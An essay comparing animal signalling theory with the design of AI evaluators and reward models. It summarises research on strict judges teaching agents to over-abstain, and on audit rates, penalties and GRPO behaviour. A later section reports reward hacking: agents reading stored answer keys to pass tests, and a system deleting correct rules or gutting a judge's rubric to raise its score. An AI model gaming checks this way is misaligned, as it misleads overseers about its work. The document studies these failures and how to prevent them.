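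Some hosts may accept cuckoo eggs only because they haven't yet evolved a defence. Dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own, although cuckoos target them about as often as they target hosts that reject. By contrast, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) argue in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* that acceptance among great reed warblers is a compromise. Almost all of these birds could reject an obviously foreign egg. Those that accepted cuckoo eggs tended to breed in mid-season, when more of the females are young. Young females' own eggs vary more, so a strict rule would make them reject more of their own. Likewise, we can't tell whether an evaluator's threshold is sensible or neglected just by seeing that it lets some bad outputs through.

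Some receivers should be far more tolerant than a cuckoo's host. Certain orchids offer no nectar and attract bees by resembling flowers that do. A bee that visits an empty flower wastes a little time, while a bee that skips a full one misses a meal. If missing the meal is five times as bad as wasting the time, the bee should visit any flower with at least a one in six chance of nectar. Deceptive flowers can benefit from this tolerance while they are rare, but bees might learn to avoid them if they became common. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* (Jasim, Khudair and colleagues, 2026) describes honeybees learning to avoid odours linked to a bad taste or to the after-effects of a toxin, though this doesn't show that they learn as readily from missing nectar.

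### Why wrongful rejections cost more in training

How strict an AI evaluator should be depends on whether it is grading finished work or training an agent. For finished work, it is reasonable to treat accepting bad work as the worse mistake. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrongly approved agent may go into use, while a wrongly rejected one only has to try again. During training, each wrongful rejection also changes the agent, and a strict evaluator can teach it to withhold answers it would have got right.

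Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this effect in 814 training runs. They trained two agents, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. With an accurate evaluator, answering therefore had the higher expected reward only when the agent was more likely to be right than wrong. Each run trained an agent with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 new ones. The evaluators included an answer key, five judges of roughly the agents' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose.

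The smaller judges returned a probability that each answer was correct. When they accepted every answer scored above 0.5, the agents learned to answer almost every question, including many they got wrong. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. The table shows the results for Llama, judged by Qwen3.5, on questions about well-known people, places and works. The first two error rates describe the judge's verdicts before training, and the other columns describe the trained agent on new questions. True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct verdicts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

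| Judge's threshold | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agent says "I don't know" | Known capitals of former states refused | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 1% | 0% | 81.7 |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 26% | 42% | 81.0 |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 48% | 88% | 74.3 |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 61% | 98% | 69.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the agent had already stopped giving 42% of the former-state capitals it knew. A developer looking only at overall results might well choose this threshold anyway, because the judge accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, and the agent earned nearly the same true reward as at 0.50 with a third as many wrong answers. The threshold also does best on a standard formula. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), if a judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the strength of the training signal is proportional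 to one minus the sum of the two error rates. This is 0.56 at 0.80, the highest value in the table. That condition did not hold here, because the judge's errors also depended on the subject.

### Twelve verdicts that cost a whole category

The test questions covered the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all the present-day ones. After training with the strictest version of the Qwen judge, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 but only 1% of the present-day states.

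Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about capitals of former states. The untrained agent answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers, even though it had not rated them as wrong. It accepted only answers that scored above 0.98, and it gave "Rome" a 0.96 chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic.

To test whether these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at the 0.80 threshold into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. They ran each version three times, and every run in which the grader rejected the twelve answers produced more refusals than any run in which it accepted them. This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals.

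In a similar experiment with the rejections of a stricter Mistral judge, rejecting only four of the twelve answers raised the share of questions about capitals that Llama refused from 31% to 85%. Rejecting all twelve raised it to 97%. The 31% suggests that strictness does some damage even when none of the twelve answers is rejected.

The agents distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The agent trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day ones.

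The agents still knew the answers. When Yue and Vance prevented the agent trained by the strict Qwen judge from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. The loss was also hard to see in overall figures, because the judges had mainly changed which questions the agents refused. On average, agents trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for agents trained with random rejections when they said "I don't know" equally often.

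A panel did no better, because its judges tended to reject the same answers. Yue and Vance took a majority vote of five judges and made it as strict as the strictest single judges. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, depending on the agent. After training with it, Qwen refused 85% of the questions about capitals and Llama refused 95%. A more lenient panel rejected only two of the twelve answers for one agent and four for the other, so it might do less harm, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

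The loss extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama agents trained by strict judges refused to give 83% of the answers they had been sure of before training. Agents trained with equally strict random rejections refused to give 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused to give 3%.

These results come from short factual questions and fairly small agents, and repeated runs could differ widely. At the 0.80 threshold, the share of former-state capitals refused ranged from 10% to 68% across five runs. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in judges' verdicts on open-ended requests, but they found that wrongful rejections did not cluster by category and so had nothing to train on. It is therefore unclear how often a strict judge would cause such losses in longer answers.

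### What carries over to new questions

To find out which of an evaluator's errors spread, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 0 means what the agent learned applied only to the training questions, and 1 means the effect was just as strong on new ones.

| The evaluator's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary fixed set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
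| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's rejections of correct answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

An agent rewarded for a wrong answer memorised it for that question and rarely made a related mistake elsewhere. An evaluator's preferences about the form of an answer spread much more to other questions, because the agent can use the same form for any question. This fits the exploits in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Zhou, such as empty symbols and neat but faulty working. Preferences about kinds of question also spread, because the agent can recognise the kind from the question alone.

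The evaluator's knowledge hardly carried over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained agents with untrained ones that sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" where those answers agreed least. Even agents trained with the answer key or Claude Sonnet 5.5 were no better than these untrained agents at choosing which new questions to answer. These evaluators' knowledge led to only about one extra correct answer per hundred questions.

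Wrongful rejections can do harm even when they aren't concentrated in one category. On the NQ-open question set, the answer key accepted only a few short phrasings, so it rejected 37–39% of correct answers, spread across all kinds of questions. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions. In four of six runs, Qwen refused every question and also lost knowledge, as its accuracy when forced to answer fell from 26% before training to 4%.

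### Setting the threshold in practice

A developer can start by running the judge on a sample of the agent's answers with known correctness and recording both error rates at several thresholds. The average cost per answer is then

(share wrong × A × wrong answers accepted) + (share correct × R × correct answers rejected).

Before training, 83% of Llama's answers were correct. With R = 1 and A = 5, the thresholds in the table from 0.50 to 0.98 give losses of 0.52, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.48. The loss is lowest at 0.80, close to the 5/6 given by the simple rule. The strictest threshold has the lowest loss only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 17 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Probably few developers who choose such a strict threshold have checked that this is true for them.

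This calculation treats every rejection separately, so it would still miss the lost capitals. Before training, the developer should also count the judge's rejections by kind of question, which doesn't require an answer key. Yue and Vance suggest using answers that the untrained agent gives almost every time, since most of these are correct. When Llama gave the same answer at least 31 times out of 32, it was right 92% of the time. Strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 46% overall for Llama.

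The categories have to be narrow enough to show where rejections concentrate. Strict judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident correct answers about capitals, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. That overall figure would have hidden the rejections of answers about the capitals of former states. At the 0.80 threshold, the counts also failed to predict which kinds of question the agent would refuse most. The developer should therefore repeat the check after training, using questions the agent could answer before, to see which kinds it now refuses.

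If the judge rejects most of one category, correcting a few verdicts by hand may be enough, as the experiment with the twelve answers suggests. Giving the judge a reference answer can also help. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the agents lost almost none of the capitals when the judge saw the reference answers. The developer can also leave doubtful cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and gives no verdict if it is still uncertain afterward. The method sets the uncertainty limit so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen level. The developer would still need to check whether the unjudged cases fall mostly in one category.

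When the goal is only to teach an agent to admit uncertainty, a judge may be unnecessary. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained agent. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, agents trained this way earned a true reward within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse where the agent's consistent answers were often wrong. On one such set of questions, Qwen finished 3.4 points below where training with the answer key would have put it. A small sample of questions with known answers is enough to check for this problem before training.

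The threshold also needs to change as the agent changes. If the share of bad outputs falls from 30% to 5%, the evidence ratio needed for rejection rises from 0.47 to 3.8, so the original threshold would reject too much good work. Discovering an exploit is a reason to become stricter. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, grey bushchats accepted most blue model eggs, but most of the birds rejected such eggs after encountering an obviously foreign one.

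An evaluator with a lower error rate at the start of training can still lead to a worse result. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared two checkers that accepted some wrong numbers close to the correct answer. One accepted errors in both directions, while the other accepted errors on only one side and so began with a lower false-positive rate. Training against the one-sided checker ended worse, apparently because it pushed the agent steadily towards errors on that side.

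Changing the threshold helps only while good and bad outputs still look different to the evaluator. If an agent learns to make its bad outputs look exactly like its good ones, the evidence ratio is 1 for every output. An evaluator following the rule then accepts everything if the share of bad outputs is below R/(R + A) and rejects everything if it is above.

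## Making honesty pay better than deception

When good and bad outputs look the same, no threshold can separate them, but an evaluator can still change how each kind is rewarded. Many animal signals stay reliable even though the signaller would gain from a successful lie. Biologists disagree about why, but both sides of the current debate accept that a signal stays honest when lying would do the signaller more harm than good. Developers can create this incentive with checks, penalties and credit for saying "I don't know", but training doesn't always produce the behavior a rational agent would choose under the same incentive.

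### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, describes this first version as a survival test. Weak males with large tails soon die, so a female who picks a male with a large tail picks one that has passed the test. But then all surviving males would have much the same tail, and real tails vary. In 1977 Zahavi revised the idea so that each male grows only as large a tail as he can bear.

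Alan Grafen turned this into a mathematical model in 1990. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, give a male's fitness in Grafen's example as

fitness = pʳ × qᵃ.

Here q is the male's quality, between 0 and 1, and a is how strongly he advertises, so qᵃ is his chance of surviving. p is the response he gets from females, and r sets how much that response adds to his reproduction. Each extra unit of advertising multiplies his chance of surviving by q. If it also multiplies his reproductive success by 1.5, a male with a quality of 0.9 gains overall, because 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while a male with a quality of 0.5 loses, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Better males therefore advertise more, and females can infer quality from the display. Many biologists took the model as proof of the handicap principle, the claim that signals must burden the sender to be reliable.

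### When a signal separates good from bad

With only two types of signaller, honesty requires that a good signaller gain more from the response than it loses by sending the signal, and that a bad signaller would lose more than it gains. The two types can differ in either what they lose or what they gain.

The standard example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model of begging that Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use to compare kinds of honesty. A chick is either needy or healthy, and its parent can't see which. The chick can beg at a cost c. If the parent feeds it, the parent loses d, while a needy chick gains a and a healthy chick gains a smaller amount, b. Because the two are related, each counts a share k of the other's gains and losses as its own. Only needy chicks beg if

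a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

Suppose food is worth a = 0.8 to a needy chick and b = 0.4 to a healthy one, the parent loses d = 0.3 by giving it, and their relatedness is k = 0.5. Feeding a needy chick is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.3 it loses, but feeding a healthy one is worth only 0.2. After subtracting kd = 0.15 for the parent's loss, a needy chick gains 0.65 from being fed and a healthy one gains 0.25. If every chick loses the same amount by begging, begging is honest when that amount is between 0.25 and 0.65, because only needy chicks gain enough from the food to make up for it.

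If begging subtracts only 0.1 from a chick's gain, healthy chicks benefit from begging too, but the signal can still carry some information. In a hybrid equilibrium, needy chicks always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents feed only some of the chicks that beg. If a quarter of chicks are needy, the numbers above give an equilibrium in which a third of healthy chicks beg and parents respond 40% of the time. Half of the begging chicks are then needy, compared with a quarter of all chicks. A healthy chick's average gain from begging is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.15) = 0.1 before the subtraction, so begging leaves it no better or worse off.

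Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed in 2013 that partly honest, or hybrid, equilibria like this one also exist in other signalling games. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 random versions of the begging game that allowed full honesty and 1,000 that allowed the hybrid. The hybrid evolved much more often than full honesty, including when chicks could choose between a signal that reduced their fitness more and one that reduced it less.

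The hybrid lasts because parents respond less when more chicks lie. According to *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017), biologists usually explain bluffing in animal contests in a similar way, by saying that the gain from a bluff depends on how many others are bluffing. A reward model with fixed weights doesn't respond less as bluffing becomes more common, so an agent that gains from one bluff has no reason to stop.

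### Why honest signallers may pay nothing

The needy chick makes a sacrifice every time it begs, but honest signalling doesn't require one. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) describes a toy model in which an animal can signal any quality up to its own without penalty, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality, because a weaker signal would earn a poorer response and a stronger one would be fatal. Receivers learn each signaller's quality exactly, and the signallers lose nothing. Lachmann and colleagues also proved that under a smoother penalty, honest signallers can still lose as little as one likes, provided that the penalty rises sharply just above the honest level.

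Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, found the general form of the costs that keep a signaller honest. Let B(z) be the signaller's benefit from asking for an amount z, and let ẑ be the amount the receiver would want to give if it knew the signaller's quality. If costs and benefits simply add up, the signaller is honest when the extra term in its fitness is, close to ẑ,

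T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²,

where ε is greater than zero. Adding this to the benefit leaves

fitness ≈ B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)²,

which is highest at z = ẑ. The honest signaller pays or receives D, and D can be positive, zero or negative without changing which request is best. The same is true of rewards. If a developer adds two points to every possible answer to a question, the agent's best answer stays the same. A developer can therefore pay honest agents well, as long as dishonest answers earn less.

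### The dispute over handicaps

Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should abandon both the handicap principle and the term "costly signalling". They argue that honesty depends on good and bad signallers facing different trade-offs, in which an animal can't increase one component of fitness without reducing another. They point out that even the peacock's train doesn't hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster. In the laboratory game in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, people signalled honestly whenever good and bad signallers faced different trade-offs, whether honest signals were costly, free or even profitable.

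In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a universal law. But they maintain that a signal which costs bad signallers more can be honest, and that honest signallers will also bear some of the cost if it rises gradually. They call this the handicap hypothesis and consider it one mechanism among several. On this view, honest signals range from cost-free to costly, and only studies of real animals can show where each signal falls in that range.

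Much of the disagreement is about words. Both sides accept Számadó and Bergstrom's joint 2001 result that the potential cost of deception keeps signallers honest. They differ over the evidence for real handicaps. Számadó and colleagues see no clear case of one, while Chisausky and colleagues consider the question open.

An evaluator's requirement that makes every answer harder to produce doesn't encourage honesty unless it is harder to meet with bad work than with good work. Asking for ten citations, for example, doesn't help if the agent can attach ten plausible citations to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. Számadó and colleagues expect deception in this situation. If edible and toxic butterflies can produce the same wing pattern equally easily, both will have it.

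### Signals tied to quality and signals that others check

Some signals are physically tied to what they show. A spider that shakes its web reveals its weight, because a heavier spider shakes the web more. Biologists call such signals indices. Chisausky and colleagues argue that animals could fake most supposed indices, but only by harming themselves in some way. A red deer stag could grow a longer neck to deepen its roar without becoming a better fighter, but the neck would probably harm it more than the bluff would help. Only a signal that directly displays a quality is impossible to fake. A difficult dance proves that a bird is agile, but not that it is good at finding food.

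Other signals are easy to produce, and receivers keep them honest by punishing bluffers. The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has facial markings that indicate fighting ability. Weak fighters with the markings of strong ones suffer much more aggression from other wasps. Chisausky and colleagues cite 2004 work by Tibbetts and Dale suggesting that the markings require almost no resources, so the only penalty for bluffing is social.

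Lachmann and colleagues used this difference to predict when signals will place little burden on the sender. A rival can check what a sparrow's dark throat patch signals by moving closer or starting a fight, but a peahen can't check a male's genes before she mates, because their effects show only later, in her offspring. Signals that burden the sender little should therefore be common where interests agree or receivers can check the claim, and more burdensome signals should be common elsewhere. An AI evaluator is better placed if it can check claims as the sparrow's rival does, so developers should prefer tasks and answer formats that make checking easy.

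Punishment has two drawbacks. Lachmann and colleagues note that receivers punish the signal they think they saw, so if sparrows often misread each other's patches, even honest birds get into harmful fights. Punishing also burdens the punisher, and Fraser discusses why any animal would do it. A developer faces a similar problem. When audits work, agents rarely bluff, so the audits find little and look like a waste of money. If the developer then cuts them, agents can benefit from bluffing again.

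### Audits, penalties and "I don't know"

Most rewards for factual questions give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. Harris's model of selection likewise assumed that deception increases an agent's fitness, but a developer can make deception reduce it.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and so does a wrong answer that nobody detects. "I don't know" earns 0.5, and a detected wrong answer costs P. The developer audits a random share r of answers, and for now every audit reaches the right verdict. If the agent knows its answer is wrong, bluffing earns on average

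(1 − r) − rP = 1 − r(1 + P).

This is less than 0.5, so that bluffing stops paying, when

r > 0.5/(1 + P).

The audit rate must exceed 25% if P is 1, and 10% if P is 4.

These rates deter only bluffs that the agent knows to be wrong. An agent whose answer has a chance p of being right earns 1 − (1 − p)r(1 + P) on average by answering. With P = 1 and an audit rate of 25%, this is above 0.5 for any p greater than zero, so every guess with some chance of success is worth making. The developer has to audit more to make the agent answer only when it is fairly sure.

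| Penalty P | Audit rate that stops known bluffs | Rate for answering only above 50% confidence | Rate for answering only above 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | Impossible |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 5% | 10% | 25% |

Real audits make mistakes. Let s be the share of wrong answers that an audit catches and m the share of correct answers that it wrongly fails. Answering instead of abstaining gains 0.5 if nothing goes wrong. The expected loss from an audit is r(1 + P)s for a wrong answer and r(1 + P)m for a correct one. Honesty therefore pays if

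r(1 + P)m < 0.5 < r(1 + P)s,

which is the two-type condition again, with the audit as the cost of the signal. If audits catch only 70% of wrong answers, the rates that stop known bluffs rise from 25%, 10% and 5% to 36%, 14% and 7%.

An audit that fails a correct answer is like a sparrow that misreads another sparrow. With a penalty of 4 and an audit rate of 50%, if audits fail one correct answer in five, even an agent that is certain it is right gains nothing by answering. The agent would then learn to withhold good answers, as agents did under the strict judges that Yue and Vance tested. Before raising the penalty, a developer should measure how often audits fail correct answers.

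### How training can undo these incentives

Only the product r(1 + P) matters in the formulas above, but under standard GRPO a large penalty can't replace frequent audits, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one of eight answers to a question is a bluff and the other seven are "I don't know". Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that the bluff then gets an advantage of +√7 (about 2.65) if its reward is above the others' and −√7 if it is below, regardless of the size of the penalty.

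A bluff that escapes detection therefore gets +2.65 and one that an audit catches gets −2.65. Training discourages such bluffs only if audits catch more than half of them, whether P is 1 or 100. With P = 4 and an audit rate of 20%, a similar calculation shows that GRPO favours bluffs even when two, four or seven of the eight answers are bluffs. Versions of GRPO that subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation don't have this problem, so they are the better choice for anyone who relies on rare but heavy penalties.

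Penalties for wrong answers can also make an agent abstain on every question. Che and colleagues studied a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A rational agent would answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% if λ is 4.5. But if the agent's average accuracy is below this level, answering everything loses points, and training can make it less likely to answer across all questions at once. As answers become rarer, the updates that could restore the good ones shrink. The KL penalty weakens by the same factor, so it doesn't reverse the decline.

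Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve shows improvement as the agent stops answering. Che and colleagues proved this for simplified agents and then reproduced it in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Within ten training steps, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model eventually started answering again. Developers should therefore track how many questions the agent answers as well as its reward.

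Other experiments show how sensitive models are to the size of the credit. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. With a credit of 0.3, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters said "I don't know" to 41% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer correct ones. The same credit made a Granite model with 2 billion parameters abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, the credit failed to reduce wrong answers, mainly because the models hardly ever said "I don't know" to begin with, so training had little to reinforce.

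*KARL* (2026) attributes early collapse to what GRPO's groups contain. At the start of training, many of the groups that teach the agent about abstaining contain only wrong answers and refusals. Any credit for refusing then makes refusal the best response in the group, and the agent may give up before it has learned to answer correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the credit separately for each question, at one minus the agent's estimated chance of being right, and adjusts it if the agent refuses too much or too little. If that chance is 30%, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. Before any adjustment, the break-even point is still 50%, as with a fixed credit of 0.5, but the difference between the average rewards for abstaining and answering is twice as large.

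Che and colleagues prefer to remove the choice. In their method, the agent always answers and reports its confidence, c. It earns one reward for being right and another of

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average of this second reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c), so it is highest when the agent reports c = q. An agent with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average for saying so and 0.43 for reporting 90%. The reward for being right is also necessary, since otherwise the agent could get full marks by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The developer decides how much confidence to require only when the system goes into use.

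In experiments, this training raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. But it depends on a reliable verdict. If a model judge supplies the verdict, the agent learns to report the chance that the judge will accept its answer, which may be high even if the answer is wrong but persuasive.

### When a scoring rule rewards effort and when it rewards tricks

An agent that can improve its work, instead of just answering or abstaining, has more ways to raise its score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse when a scoring rule can make real effort the agent's best option. In their example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both scores, or can cheat on the test or look up the homework answers online.

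Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to their homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, cheating adds 3 points an hour to the grade and studying adds 2. If both scores count equally, studying still adds 2, but cheating and looking up answers each add only 1.5. Studying is the best use of time whenever the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

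Now suppose each trick adds 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with half an hour of each trick and raise both scores by 2.5 points instead of 2. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule that rewards higher scores can induce the intended effort if and only if the agent can't convert that effort into other activities that raise its scores more. They also prove that if any such rule works, a simple weighted sum does too.

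Using several criteria therefore protects an evaluator only if good work raises them all with less effort than a mixture of tricks does. If no set of weights achieves this, the developer has to make the tricks less productive, which audits can do. If audits cancel a quarter of the points from each trick in the second example, the tricks earn 3.75 points an hour. Studying then earns the most points per hour again, if the test counts for 47% to 53% of the grade.

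Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider keeping a rule secret a robust alternative, because people can learn about it by watching its decisions. Each reward an agent receives in training is such a decision. In their model, the agent always finds the most profitable mix of activities. But an agent may never discover some tricks during training, so a rule that fails their test could still work for a while.

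### Executable checks and how agents get around them

Running a program, like watching the bird's dance, directly shows what the program does, but only on the inputs tested. Wen and colleagues' programming agents exploited this gap. An agent can also pass an incomplete check by finding a way around the task itself.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several such failures, mostly in contract review, from systems that rewrote their own prompts to score higher. In one case, agents found answer keys stored in their working environment and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another, the system deleted correct compliance rules from a prompt so that its output would match a faulty label.

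A third failure involved a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. A second model was rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the broken instructions.

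Wahi now runs the agents where they can't reach the answers and doesn't let any component both propose a change and apply it. Fixed mechanical checks can veto any change the model judge approves. Wahi also plants canaries, which are test cases that no honest agent can pass. For example, a question's stored answer could be a random string, which only an agent that had read the answer key would give. Honest agents almost never fail such an audit, so m is close to zero and a developer can attach a heavy penalty without discouraging good answers. But this canary catches only agents that read the key. These lessons come from one author's experience with ten small sets of tests, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

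Fresh tests offer broader protection than a fixed set, because an agent can't tailor its program to inputs it hasn't seen. If a program fails on a tenth of all inputs, it passes five random tests 59% of the time and 20 random tests 12% of the time. But if it fails on only one input in a thousand, it passes 20 tests 98% of the time. To catch rare faults, a developer needs tests that target them or a formal proof that the program meets its specification. A sound proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so an agent can't get a flawed proof accepted by making it look convincing. The agent can still exploit a gap in the specification, and if it writes the specification, it can choose an easy one.

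## Retraining the evaluator as the agent changes

A check that stops an agent's current tricks may miss the ones it learns later. One remedy is to keep retraining the evaluator on the agent's newest outputs, much as natural selection keeps changing how animals respond to signals. In animals, this sometimes produces reliable signals and sometimes a continuing race between signaler and receiver. The outcome depends largely on what changes in the receiver. An evaluator can also learn the wrong things from the agent's outputs.

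### Resistance that drives exaggeration

In *Chase-Away Sexual Selection*, Holland and Rice (1998) described how an evolutionary race between males and females could start. Males evolve a display that exploits a bias females already have, and females mate more often than is good for them. Females that respond less then do better, so males need a stronger display to get the same response, which favours still more resistance. They predicted that females would often win this race, leaving males with burdensome ornaments that help only because females respond even less to males without them. Pizzari and Snook, in *Sexual conflict and sexual selection*, contrast this with traditional models, in which choosing a partner raises the average fitness of both sexes.

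A male decorated cricket gives his mate a lump of jelly to eat, which has no measurable effect on her survival or reproduction. In *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects*, Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle (2006) suspected that the jelly contains substances that put females off mating again, and that female decorated crickets have become resistant to them. To test this, they fed the jelly to female house crickets, whose males give no such gift. House crickets that had eaten it took a median of 70 minutes to mate again after courtship resumed, compared with 17 minutes for those that had not. Decorated crickets took about 4 minutes whether or not they had eaten it.

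The team did not identify the substances, and in one experiment the jelly had no effect on house crickets that had not mated before the experiment. A comparison of two species also can't show that the ancestors of decorated crickets were ever susceptible. Other critics criticized the theory itself. Rosenthal and Servedio argued in 1999 that it doesn't properly distinguish resistance from preference, and Getty argued that it describes signalling that is noisy but basically honest. Rice and Holland replied that comparisons across related species could distinguish resistance from preference.

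If the interpretation is right, the males' trick stopped having a visible effect in their own species and could be detected only in receivers that had never adapted to it. An agent's outputs may likewise still contain tricks that the retrained evaluator ignores but users would fall for. Developers can look for these by showing the outputs to people who took no part in the training.

### Raising the threshold or ignoring the feature

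Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, separated two ways for a female to resist. In their model, the chance that she mates with a male she meets has the same form as a reward model's predicted preference:

1 / (1 + exp(−S(P − T))),

where P is the strength of his display, T is the threshold at which the chance is 50%, and S is her sensitivity, or how steeply the chance rises with the display.

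Suppose the sensitivity S is 2. A male whose display is at the threshold has a 50% chance of being accepted, and one more unit of display raises it to 88%. If females raise the threshold by three units, males who add three units return to 50%, and one further unit again adds 38 percentage points. But if females cut their sensitivity to 0.2, an extra unit raises the chance only from 50% to 55%. At zero sensitivity, a bigger display doesn't raise the chance at all, and its disadvantages push males back towards a plainer one.

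Earlier models, in which only the threshold could evolve, predicted that races would be common. Rowe and colleagues found races much less likely when sensitivity can also evolve, unless females need their sensitivity for something else, such as finding food. In that case, females stay partly sensitive and males exploit this, which substantially harms the females. The model includes only one display, but Rowe and colleagues suggest that males may evolve another when females stop responding to the first. Similarly, the agents that Lyu and colleagues trained soon found another exploit when a rule blocked their first.

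If an evaluator raises its threshold from two citations to five, the agent will probably learn to add three more. If the evaluator stops rewarding the number of citations, the agent has no reason to pad. But good answers often need sources, so an evaluator that ignores citations loses useful information. The evaluator has to tell useful citations from useless ones, for instance by checking whether each supports its claim.

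### How a lure can become a reliable signal

Some fish have learned to make such a distinction. In several species of Mexican goodeids, or splitfins, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail that looks like a wriggling damselfly larva. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) says the band attracts females but also distracts them from real prey.

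Biologists compared six species of fish and found that females of all six spent more time near males with a conspicuous band, even when males of their own species had none. Fish from species without a conspicuous band also bit at it, but fish from the species with the most conspicuous bands rarely did. Females of those species seem to have separated their response to food from their response to mates, so that males can no longer attract them by resembling food.

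The band may now reliably indicate a male's condition. Male tails had about three times as much damage as female tails, mostly around the band, and males that had to regrow clipped fins lost weight. But the experiments did not show that a weak male would lose more from displaying the band than a strong one, or that females that choose mates by it have better offspring.

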